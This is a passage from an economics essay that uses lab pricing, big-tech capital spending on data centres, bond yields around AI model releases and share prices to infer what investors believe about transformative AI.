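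Competition makes it hard to keep prices up. In April 2026 Willison described V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as almost on the frontier at a fraction of the price. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so other companies can run the models without paying DeepSeek. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. A closed laboratory could therefore charge a high price for its lead only briefly.

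Anthropic's third-quarter revenue nevertheless grew about twelvefold from a year earlier, to $17 billion, according to the same Fortune report. Customers evidently kept paying for the newest models while older capabilities became cheap. But the company had a $567 million operating loss that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Some of the value it created went to its suppliers, so investors who treated its revenue as captured value would have overestimated their share.

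Market concentration should help the laboratories, because a few sellers can often keep prices well above cost. The strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the cost of computing kept most newcomers out. Open-weight rivals and competition among the three leaders limited this advantage. On this evidence, Nordhaus's 2.2% is probably too low for investors in a leading laboratory, especially since it excludes the normal return on investment. A share as high as 25% is hard to reconcile with how fast prices were falling.

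A company that built AGI could capture a far larger share of the gains than any in Nordhaus's data. Arrow noted that someone with valuable information can keep it secret and use it alone, but may not be able to exploit it as well as others could. AI companies in 2026 had that problem, so they sold access to their models to businesses that had the customers, factories and expertise needed to make the most of them. A company whose AI could do most intellectual work might need those businesses less, since it could design its own drugs or write its own software.

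OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said that if the company built AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything it could ever reach. According to Mowshowitz, he added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Governments would probably agree, and the case for taxing or seizing the gains would be stronger the more of them a laboratory's owners could keep.

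## Capital spending by the largest technology firms

By 2026 a handful of large technology companies were putting more money into AI than all venture investors combined, mostly as capital spending on data centres and chips. This spending should be more likely than other funding to reflect informed belief, because it avoids several problems of venture funding. The managers who study the technology also control the money, and the companies can borrow on good terms and have enough customers to keep a good part of any gains.

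### The record

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion in 2022, about the same in 2023, and $381 billion in 2025, according to company filings collected in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blog that tracks the spending, adds the guidance that all but Oracle gave in late October 2026. The table combines both sources, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's and Oracle's past figures are for financial years, and Oracle's 2026 figure is a forecast from June.

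| Firm | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | 2027 (June estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a larger total of up to $828 billion for 2026. This total doesn't continue the series that began at $155 billion, because it leaves out Oracle and includes SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI and expects to spend up to $88 billion. The comparable figure is about $800 billion, roughly five times the 2022 level.

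None of the four firms that Fitzgerald follows had given a number for 2027 by the end of October, though Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. According to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026), Oracle planned to spend up to $95 billion in the financial year ending in May 2027, up from $55.7 billion the year before. It expected customers to repay up to $25 billion of the planned spending.

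Outside forecasts of capital spending in 2027 differ partly because they cover different firms. Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American firms to spend $1.2 trillion (the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, *AI giants' spending set to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027*, 2026). The rating agency S&P expected six firms, including Oracle and SpaceX, to spend more than $1.3 trillion (Sina, *S&P: hyperscale cloud providers' AI infrastructure investment to exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027*, 2026). The research firm TrendForce expected nine firms, four of them Chinese, to spend more than $1.5 trillion (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

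Wachter and Wachter put the spending at 1.2% of US GDP in 2025, just below the late-1990s telecommunications boom's peak of about 1.5%. They expected it to reach 2.4% in 2026. These percentages are rough because the firms' figures include spending abroad.

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Over the previous twelve months, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. S&P did not expect the six firms' cash flow to recover until 2029. These figures make it harder to explain the spending as Sarma and colleagues did, by suggesting that a few very rich companies might have no better use for their money. Firms that borrow or give up share buybacks to build data centres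 must think the data centres are worth something, though they could have several reasons.

### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter try to work out what the firms must believe. They assume the spending breaks even, meaning that the last dollar earns exactly the return investors require, and ask how much AI must have raised the firms' productivity to make so much new equipment worth buying.

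They first estimate the value of the equipment the firms had before the boom. They assume that a quarter of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what was lost. This gives a stock of $155 billion divided by 0.25, or $620 billion.

Each additional dollar of equipment earns less than the one before, because firms take the best opportunities first. They stop buying when the last dollar earns 40 cents a year, enough to cover the 25% that wears out and a 15% return. In the standard production function that Wachter and Wachter use, a firm whose productivity rises by a factor of m reaches that point with m times as much equipment and produces m times as much. An error in the 15% return would not change this ratio.

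Suppose productivity jumped just before 2024. In the first year the firms have to increase their stock from $620 billion to $620 billion × m and replace the $155 billion that wore out. In each of the next three years they only have to replace a quarter of the larger stock, which costs $155 billion × m. In billions of dollars, the four years cost

(620m − 620 + 155) + 3 × 155m = 1,085m − 465

The five firms' actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion (226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090). Setting the two equal gives m = 2,917 / 1,085, or about 2.7. If the firms are not wasting their money, AI must have made this part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive.

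With 2.7 times as much equipment, the firms would own about $1.05 trillion more of it. At a yearly return of 40 cents per dollar, the added equipment would have to earn about $420 billion a year after staff and electricity costs. Goldman Sachs calculated that the firms would need about $300 billion of yearly AI revenue to break even. Microsoft's AI business was earning $37 billion a year in early 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at a yearly rate. Reaching $420 billion would take several more years of fast growth, but a firm could believe in that growth without expecting AGI.

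### How firm the estimate is

The factor of 2.7 depends on several inputs, and $1,090 billion of the $2,452 billion had not been spent or announced. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 total from signed contracts, lease commitments and recent growth. If the firms spent no more in 2027 than the $755 billion expected for 2026, the factor would be 2.4. If equipment loses 15% of its value each year instead of 25%, as it might because buildings and power lines outlast chips, the factor is 2.2.

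The timing of the spending has the opposite effect. In the model the firms buy most of their equipment in the first year, but in reality they bought most of it towards the end, so little of it had time to wear out. Adding up the stock year by year, with a quarter wearing out each year, gives about $2.16 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting level. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that later spending implies a bigger jump.

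They also repeat the calculation for each firm, as if it would be the only one to survive.

| Firm | 2022 spending | 2024–2027 spending | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

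Oracle's spending has grown by the largest multiple because its cloud business was small in 2022. Measured from the $9 billion it spent in 2023, the multiple would be about 3.6. Amazon's 2022 figure includes warehouses and delivery centres, which hide how fast its AI spending has grown. The difference in multiples therefore doesn't mean that Oracle's managers think AI is three times as important as Amazon's managers do.

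### What Wachter and Wachter assume

The productivity factor is the only part of the forecast that comes from capital spending. On its own, it would add about 5% to American GDP by 2030. That is much more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, but it is less than 1% a year and far short of transformative AI.

The more dramatic scenarios come from further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

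| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The names are theirs, and an extra 20% of GDP might or might not be the start of a change as large as the industrial revolution.

They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they note that published forecasts of AGI vary widely. The spending data can't show whether the 50% figure is right, because the firms in the model don't consider further jumps until 2028, after the data end. With a 10% chance in each year, the moderate scenario would have an 81% chance, and the average addition to GDP would fall from about 26% to under 9%.

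Wachter and Wachter assume a 4% chance of a jump each year after 2030, which they derive from share prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends of about 1.06% of their share price. Wachter and Wachter assume that shareholders want about 8% a year, which combines a 2.7% return on safe government bonds after inflation with a 5% premium for risk. To provide that return, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. If each jump multiplies productivity by 2.7, a 4% yearly chance of one gives that growth rate on average.

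This calculation relies on an assumed 5% premium, and a 3% premium would lower the yearly chance of a jump to about 2.7%. It also attributes all future dividend growth to AI, including growth that would have happened anyway. Under these assumptions, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050 in the moderate scenario and 231% in the singularity scenario. In the singularity scenario, the gain is 58% or less in one simulation in ten and 440% or more in another one in ten.

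The productivity factor also has a problem that affected the price of the invented laboratory. Firms may buy equipment because productivity has already jumped or because they think it might. Wachter and Wachter's own investment rule allows for both, and under it each of these beliefs justifies the same amount of equipment:

| Belief | Chance | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity has already jumped | Certain | 2.7 times |
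| It may jump next year | 50% | 4.9 times |
| It may jump next year | 10% | 33 times |

A manager with the first belief thinks AI is already a very good product, while one with the third thinks it has changed little so far and probably won't change much next year, but might transform the economy. A firm's spending doesn't show which of these beliefs its managers hold.

Some executives say they expect far more growth than is needed to justify the spending. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's "country of geniuses" into 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. In their model that would take about three more jumps after the first, and even the singularity scenario has only two. Musk's May 2026 prediction that the economy would double in five or six years also goes beyond that scenario.

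### The $25 trillion that nobody spent

Epoch AI reached an almost opposite conclusion with its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model. Wachter and Wachter asked what would justify the firms' spending, while Epoch AI's researchers asked how much people should spend on AI, given what it might be able to do. Their answer for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 66 times what the five firms spent.

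*GATE* (2025) introduces a model in which money pays for computing power and research, computing power lets AI do a growing share of the tasks that people do, and automation raises output, some of which goes back into AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize people's consumption over time.

The optimal investment is enormous because full automation would be worth so much. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that AI could capture much of that sum. If an extra $10 trillion brought full automation forward by one year, and AI could then do $50 trillion of work at little cost, the investment would pay for itself several times over.

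Unlike any company, the planner counts every benefit to the world, has no rivals and can use the whole world's income without persuading a lender. To make the model more realistic, Potlogea and Ho allowed for value that investors don't capture. This barely changed the optimum, so they also made investors uncertain, with a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could do all of them. Together, the two changes cut the optimum from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion.

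Even in this model, optimal spending isn't proportional to the chance that full automation is possible. When the uncertainty test halved that chance, the optimum fell by only a little over a third. Firms' beliefs therefore can't be estimated by dividing actual spending by the optimum, which would imply that they see a one or two percent chance that full automation is possible.

Besides fear of regulation and punitive taxes, Potlogea and Ho list other possible reasons for the gap. Investors may doubt that AI can automate physical work cheaply, since that needs robots. They may dislike bets whose odds they can't estimate, assume the future will resemble the past, or copy each other. The model may also be wrong in ways investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which explanation matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world was investing too little in AI, leaving aside the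 harm AI development might do.

The last explanation deserves a lot of weight. The same simulations projected that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. If the model overestimates how soon AI will produce returns, it also overestimates how much it makes sense to spend now. Limited credit is another likely cause, since a company that spent on anything like this scale would go bankrupt if its revenue came a year late, as Amodei argued about Anthropic.

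The gap shows that no large firm was acting as if it was sure of full automation within a few years, could raise as much money as it liked and would keep most of the gains. But any one of these conditions could have been missing, and only the first is about the technology.

### Spending to keep up with rivals

Competition may also lead firms to spend more than their beliefs about AI would justify. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes most of the market. In such a race, each firm invests in the hope of getting a disproportionate share, and together the firms invest more than they would if they cooperated.

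Suppose five firms compete for a $1 trillion prize, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If the other four each spend $160 billion, the fifth also does best by spending $160 billion. It then has a one-in-five chance of winning and an average profit of $40 billion. Cutting its spending to $100 billion would lower its chance of winning and reduce its average profit to $35 billion. Together, the five firms spend $800 billion. If they agreed to spend $16 billion each, their chances would stay the same and each would save $144 billion, but any one of them could then gain by spending more.

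With only two firms in the race, each would spend $250 billion, for a total of $500 billion. Going from two firms to five therefore raises total spending by 60%, even though no firm has become more optimistic about the technology.

Overconfidence makes this worse. If each of the five firms thought it had a 40% chance of winning, each would be willing to pay up to $400 billion. An observer who saw $2 trillion of spending and assumed it would break even would infer a prize of $2 trillion, twice what each firm expected.

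Even without expecting new revenue, a search engine or an online shop may spend on AI to keep customers who would otherwise go to a rival. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for spare data centres. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a September 2025 podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

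Neither statement requires a breakthrough to be likely. Suppose falling behind would cost a firm $2 trillion if superintelligence arrived, and preparing for it would waste $200 billion if it didn't. The firm should prepare if it thinks the chance of superintelligence is above about 9%. If its rivals make the same calculation, all of them prepare and none gains an advantage.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described the spending more as an opportunity than as a defence. Fitzgerald quotes him telling investors in October 2026 that it was "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Jassy admitted that spreading the cost over 25 years would be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in". Amazon can't choose the pace, partly because its competitors are building too.

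Wachter and Wachter reply to the rivalry argument with their firm-by-firm table. They argue that even if each firm planned to be the sole survivor, its spending would imply at least a doubling of productivity. This reply isn't fully convincing, because a firm that takes customers from a rival, or avoids losing its own, earns more from its equipment without anyone becoming more productive. The table shows each firm's expected gain from its spending, including business it would win or keep at a rival's expense.

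Wachter and Wachter point out that firms protecting a monopoly would build less than the technology justifies, so their spending would understate their beliefs about AI. With five or six large firms all building at once, overspending seems the more likely error in 2026. In an outside review of GATE published by Epoch AI, the reviewer similarly argues that firms in markets where the winner takes most may overinvest at first to strengthen their claim on later profits. The reviewer adds that firms ignore both the harm and the benefits AI might bring to others.

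### Suppliers who fund their customers

Some capital spending also depends on money that suppliers lend or give to their own customers. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, increased its capital spending from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $21.5 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter found that the part financed by equipment makers, mainly Nvidia, had grown more than twelvefold in a year.

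A supplier can afford to lend to customers that a bank would consider too risky. Suppose a chipmaker spends $3 billion making chips and sells them on credit for $10 billion. If the customer pays nothing, the chipmaker loses $3 billion, so the sale is worth making if the customer has at least a 30% chance of paying. A bank that lent $10 billion in cash at 10% interest would need a 91% chance. Someone who mistook the chipmaker's credit for a bank loan would think the chipmaker was almost sure the customer would succeed.

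This argument only works if the chipmaker has chips to spare. If another customer would pay $10 billion in cash for the same chips, supplying them on credit means giving up $10 billion, and the chipmaker should be as careful as a bank lending that amount. Supplier credit is therefore better evidence of confidence when chips are scarce.

Cloud companies support their customers less visibly through guarantees. By March 2026 Alphabet had promised more than $70 billion of guarantees for data centres and energy projects that other companies were building. A guarantee costs nothing unless the other company fails to pay, so it doesn't count as capital spending. A $15 billion guarantee would enable $15 billion of construction, but if Alphabet thought there was a 5% chance of having to pay in full, its expected cost would be $750 million.

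Money also circulates between laboratories and the cloud companies that own shares in them. Wachter and Wachter base part of their 2027 estimate for Amazon on commitments by OpenAI to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and by Anthropic to use up to 5 gigawatts. They estimate that the OpenAI commitment alone implies $20 billion to $30 billion of construction. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and sells it computing power. Someone who treats a laboratory's valuation and a cloud company's data centres as separate signs of confidence may therefore be counting one belief twice.

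Oracle's customers, by contrast, provide some of the capital themselves by paying in advance or bringing their own chips. Oracle reported that these arrangements covered $75 billion of its large AI contracts, which greatly reduced the amount it had to raise. Wachter and Wachter estimate that at the peak of construction the computing hardware installed in Oracle's data centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times the company's reported capital spending. That hardware mostly reflects the customers' optimism, while Oracle mainly has to believe that they will keep paying.

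### Telling fear from belief

Fear of rivals and belief in a breakthrough can lead to the same budget, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. The timing of spending increases helps a little. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all raised their 2026 spending plans between January and July of that year, by Fitzgerald's count, but they may have been copying each other or reacting to the same good news about AI. A better test would be how firms respond when a rival has to cut back for reasons unrelated to AI. Firms driven by fear could then spend less, while firms that expected a breakthrough would carry on. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because of late deliveries, but that change is too small to be a useful test.

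A firm's attitude to a binding limit on everyone's spending would be more informative. A firm that spends only to keep up with rivals would save money and lose nothing under such a limit, whereas one that expected to win an enormous prize soon would have reason to object, unless it thought the technology was dangerous.

Some of the new capacity already has buyers. In early 2026 Microsoft had $627 billion of signed but unfulfilled orders, Oracle had $553 billion and Google's cloud business had about $460 billion. A cloud company can build for these customers without any view on AGI, as long as it trusts them to pay. Computing power that a firm buys to train its own most ambitious models, with no customer lined up, is better evidence of what the firm believes, but the firms don't publish how much of their new capacity is for each purpose.

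SpaceX has no search engine or office software that a rival's AI could replace, so its $88 billion in spending is hard to explain as defensive. The spending also matches Musk's public forecasts. In May 2026 he predicted that digital intelligence would exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years, and SpaceX told prospective shareholders that it aimed to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year. Among the largest spenders, SpaceX is probably the clearest example of belief in radical breakthroughs, though the belief may be mostly Musk's.

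The best evidence would be the forecasts managers show their boards of how much revenue a proposed data centre will bring in and when, but those are private. In public, the firms justify their spending mostly on commercial grounds. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's October 2026 earnings calls. Jassy justified Amazon's budget by predicting that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and earn a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Executives may have avoided bolder claims on these calls because shareholders were already nervous. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because of worries about AI spending.

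## Bond and share prices as a second reading

The largest technology firms' budgets are hard to interpret partly because fear of rivals can raise them. Government bonds avoid that problem, because bond buyers have no competitors to keep up with and no claim on any laboratory's profits. These buyers lend money for as long as 30 years, so their expectations about the world over that time should affect the interest rate they accept. Bonds are also easy to bet against, unlike shares in a private laboratory.

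In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to test whether investors expected transformative AI. Their post, *AGI and the EMH*, concluded that investors did not expect it within 30 years. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is publicly known.

### Why rich or doomed people save less

People save so that they have money later. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has less reason to save now, and someone who expects everyone to be dead has none. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more, so either expectation should raise interest rates. The standard formula is

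r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. Impatience, ρ, is how much people prefer having things now rather than later, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is yearly growth in consumption. The parameter σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another, so it is lower when they care more about keeping their spending even. An extra point of growth adds one point to the interest rate if σ is 1 and two points if σ is 0.5.

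With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, annual growth of 2% and σ equal to 1, the real interest rate is 3%. The three economists define transformative AI as technology that raises growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. Growth of 30% would raise the real rate to 31% if the other values stayed the same. The highest real rate in their data was under 5%.

At the end of 2022 the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%, and it had been below zero that March. Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Investors might be right that transformative AI was decades away, or they might be badly wrong, in which case traders could make at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

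### How much belief a low rate can hide

The 31% figure assumes that lenders are certain of 30% growth, but lenders who only think it possible behave differently. Suppose lenders expect 2% growth for 30 years but see some chance that growth will jump to 30% after the first 20, or some chance of extinction within the 30 years. The table gives the real rate on a 30-year bond in each case, with impatience of 1% and σ equal to 1.

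| Chance lenders see | Growth jumps to 30% | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 11.2% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the yield on a 30-year bond only slightly. If growth jumps, lenders end up about 11 times richer than they would otherwise be, so the bond's payment hardly matters to them. In the other 90% of cases, the bond is worth as much as ever. Its price therefore falls by about 9%, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to its yield over 30 years.

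The low interest rates of 2022 were good evidence that investors were not close to certain of transformative AI within 30 years, but they did little to rule out that investors saw a 10% or 20% chance. A chance that small would raise rates by only about half a point, and many other things move rates that much.

Real rates have risen since then. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In the example above, a rise of 1.15 points would require a 31% chance of explosive growth. Halperin thought central banks' fight against inflation probably explained most of the increase, and he still saw no sign that investors expected 30% growth soon. He also said 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

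AI may also raise interest rates by increasing the demand for loans. Halperin pointed to a bond of about $27 billion that Meta sold as firms borrowed to build data centres. Such borrowing could push rates up even if no lender expected a breakthrough.

### Does expected growth really move interest rates?

The post became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which tests the formula on past data. Earlier researchers mostly had to guess how much inflation people expected. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their 10-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates tended to rise by 0.2 to 1 point, or about half a point on average.

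The direction of the relationship supports the theory, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. No country in the data expected anything like 30% growth, so applying the pattern to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. If rates rose half a point for each point of growth, the predicted rise in rates would be about 15 points instead of 28. A June 2026 version of the paper still finds that rates and growth rise together.

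The evidence on extinction is indirect. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings suggest that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, though neither involves a threat to everyone at once.

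Even very fast growth might not raise interest rates if it came as new kinds of goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People have little reason to save if they expect to have ten times as much of today's food and clothing, but they might save as much as possible if they expect to be able to buy an extra 30 years of healthy life. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, and that the link between extinction risk and interest rates would still hold.

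### Collecting on the bet

Investors who think real rates are too low can sell bonds short, which pays off if rates rise. One reply to Chow and colleagues is that this bet pays off too late, because extinction or general abundance would make the winnings as useless as a laboratory's shares. Investors convinced that either is coming would then have little reason to trade, so low rates would be weak evidence of what they think.

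This reply leaves out that a trader can make money long before any AI transforms the world, as long as other investors change their minds. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years. If the real rate rises from 1.6% to 2.75%, the bond's price falls by about 29%, and anyone who bet against it can spend the profit.

The reply is stronger if other investors are convinced only at the last moment. A trader might have to pay to keep the bet open for 15 years and then enjoy the winnings for only a few months. Believers may also lack the money to move prices, since US government debt is worth about $32 trillion. Borrowing to spend now is risky too, because someone who sees a 50% chance of doom still expects to have to repay the loan half the time.

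### What happened when new models came out

If doubt about AI was keeping interest rates low, good news about AI should have raised them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on US government bonds fell around major AI model releases. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it to the end. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or Elon Musk's xAI released a major model. The average drop in yields was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and it lasted for at least six weeks.

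Much of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which is plausible because some outsiders see models early. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Thirty dates are few, and many other things move bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the pattern. In one test they drew 5,000 random sets of dates, keeping the number of releases in each year the same, and measured how yields moved around them. In another they kept the real release dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days. They also corrected for testing many different bonds.

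| Window around each release | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days either side | 4% | 8% |
| 30 trading days either side | 13% | 15% |

The percentages show how often chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme. The evidence is fairly strong for the short window and weak for the long one.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news from bad using the forecasting website Metaculus, where users predict when someone will build a general AI system. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. In the short window, randomly chosen dates matched that result 0.7% of the time. The pattern held after dropping any single release and after controlling for economic news, but dropping certain pairs or trios of releases made it statistically insignificant.

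Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that seemed to be bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were merely less good news than the others. Even around those 13, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question became slightly more confident on average that human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

Share prices make the result more puzzling. Apart from brief periods, neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved unusually around the releases, even though Nvidia sells chips to several of the laboratories. Either investors already expected the profits, or the movement in bonds had less to do with AI than it appears.

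### Doom and abundance look the same

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the formula to infer investors' beliefs from yields. The average release could have lowered investors' expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. A bond's payment would be worthless in both cases, so bond prices can't show which outcome investors expect. A fall in yields could mean that investors have become less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it.

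Andrews and Farboodi tested whether extreme outcomes were the full explanation by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds that pay on the same date. An extreme outcome would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for long-maturity bonds, so something else must have changed too.

The size of the effect is another reason to doubt this explanation. Over 30 releases, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points, so it must have started at 2.9% or higher, which adds up to at least a 59% chance over 30 years. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the formula then gives a real rate of about 6% in late 2022, when the actual rate was 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

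### Who gets rich, and who lends

Investors may instead expect AI to make some people rich and others poor. Under the formula, with σ equal to 1 and impatience of 1%, people who expect to consume 1% less each year will lend at a real rate of zero. If workers who fear for their wages buy safe bonds while those who expect to gain buy shares, good news about AI can lower interest rates.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If Maresca is right, low rates are compatible with a confident expectation of transformative AI.

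Chow and colleagues had considered the objection about unequal gains in their 2023 post and thought it overrated. They argued that prices reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so the future winners' wish to spend early would dominate. The disagreement is therefore about whether those winners can borrow against money they don't have yet. Lenders who don't share their optimism may refuse, as they may with founders seeking credit.

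A second alternative is that AI makes governments safer borrowers. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), start from official US estimates that if productivity grows 0.1 points a year more slowly for a decade, tax revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending, on programmes such as Social Security, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth should therefore greatly improve the public finances. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth raises the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. That would lower yields by far more than the 0.09 points they report for the 15 days around a typical release.

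If model releases had made US government debt safer, insuring it against default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern. Kung and colleagues also acknowledge that Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many open-weight models to the sample, for a total of 47, and its result is the hardest to explain simply. In the 15 trading days after a closed release, 30-year yields ended up 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than before the release window, while after an open release they ended up 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

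If bonds were responding to AI progress itself, open and closed releases should have moved them in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will get the gains. That would fit Maresca's model if closed models enrich a few firms and open ones spread the benefits. But the rise after open releases was less robust than the fall after closed ones, and Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. With so few releases, some of these patterns are probably due to chance.

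### Shares as insurance

Chow and colleagues think share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices, although they seem a more obvious place to look for belief in AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise both profits and the interest rate that investors use to value them. If dividends grow with the economy, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by r − g. With impatience of 1% and σ equal to 1, r − g is always 1%, so faster growth doesn't change the price. With σ equal to 0.5, raising growth from 1% to 2% cuts the price from 50 times the dividend to 33 times.

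High share prices can also reflect fear, if people buy AI shares as insurance against losing out to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote from an outline by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen, models how much this could raise prices. In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half, but most of the gains go to people who own private AI companies. The typical household's share of consumption halves, so it consumes 25% less. Listed AI companies do well in that event, so their shares pay the household when it most needs the money.

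If the yearly chance of such an event is 0.5%, AI shares in the model sell for 15.5 times their dividend and other shares for 11.1 times. At a 1% chance, the multiples are 26.5 and 13.3. Shares can therefore sell at double the usual price even when buyers think the event is very unlikely and expect it to hurt them, so an observer who took the price as a sign of great optimism would be wrong. Wachter and Wachter relied on share prices to estimate a 4% yearly chance of a productivity jump, and that estimate would be too high if buyers paid part of those prices for insurance.

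### The chance times the value of money

In all these models, what investors pay for money in a particular future depends on how likely they think that future is and how much they would value money in it. The buyer in the table thinks an outcome has a 10% chance of happening and is offered the right to $100 if it does. The calculation ignores interest, and in all but one row it assumes, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz did, that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

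| If the outcome happens | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|
| The buyer is ten times richer | $1 |
| The buyer is neither richer nor poorer | $10 |
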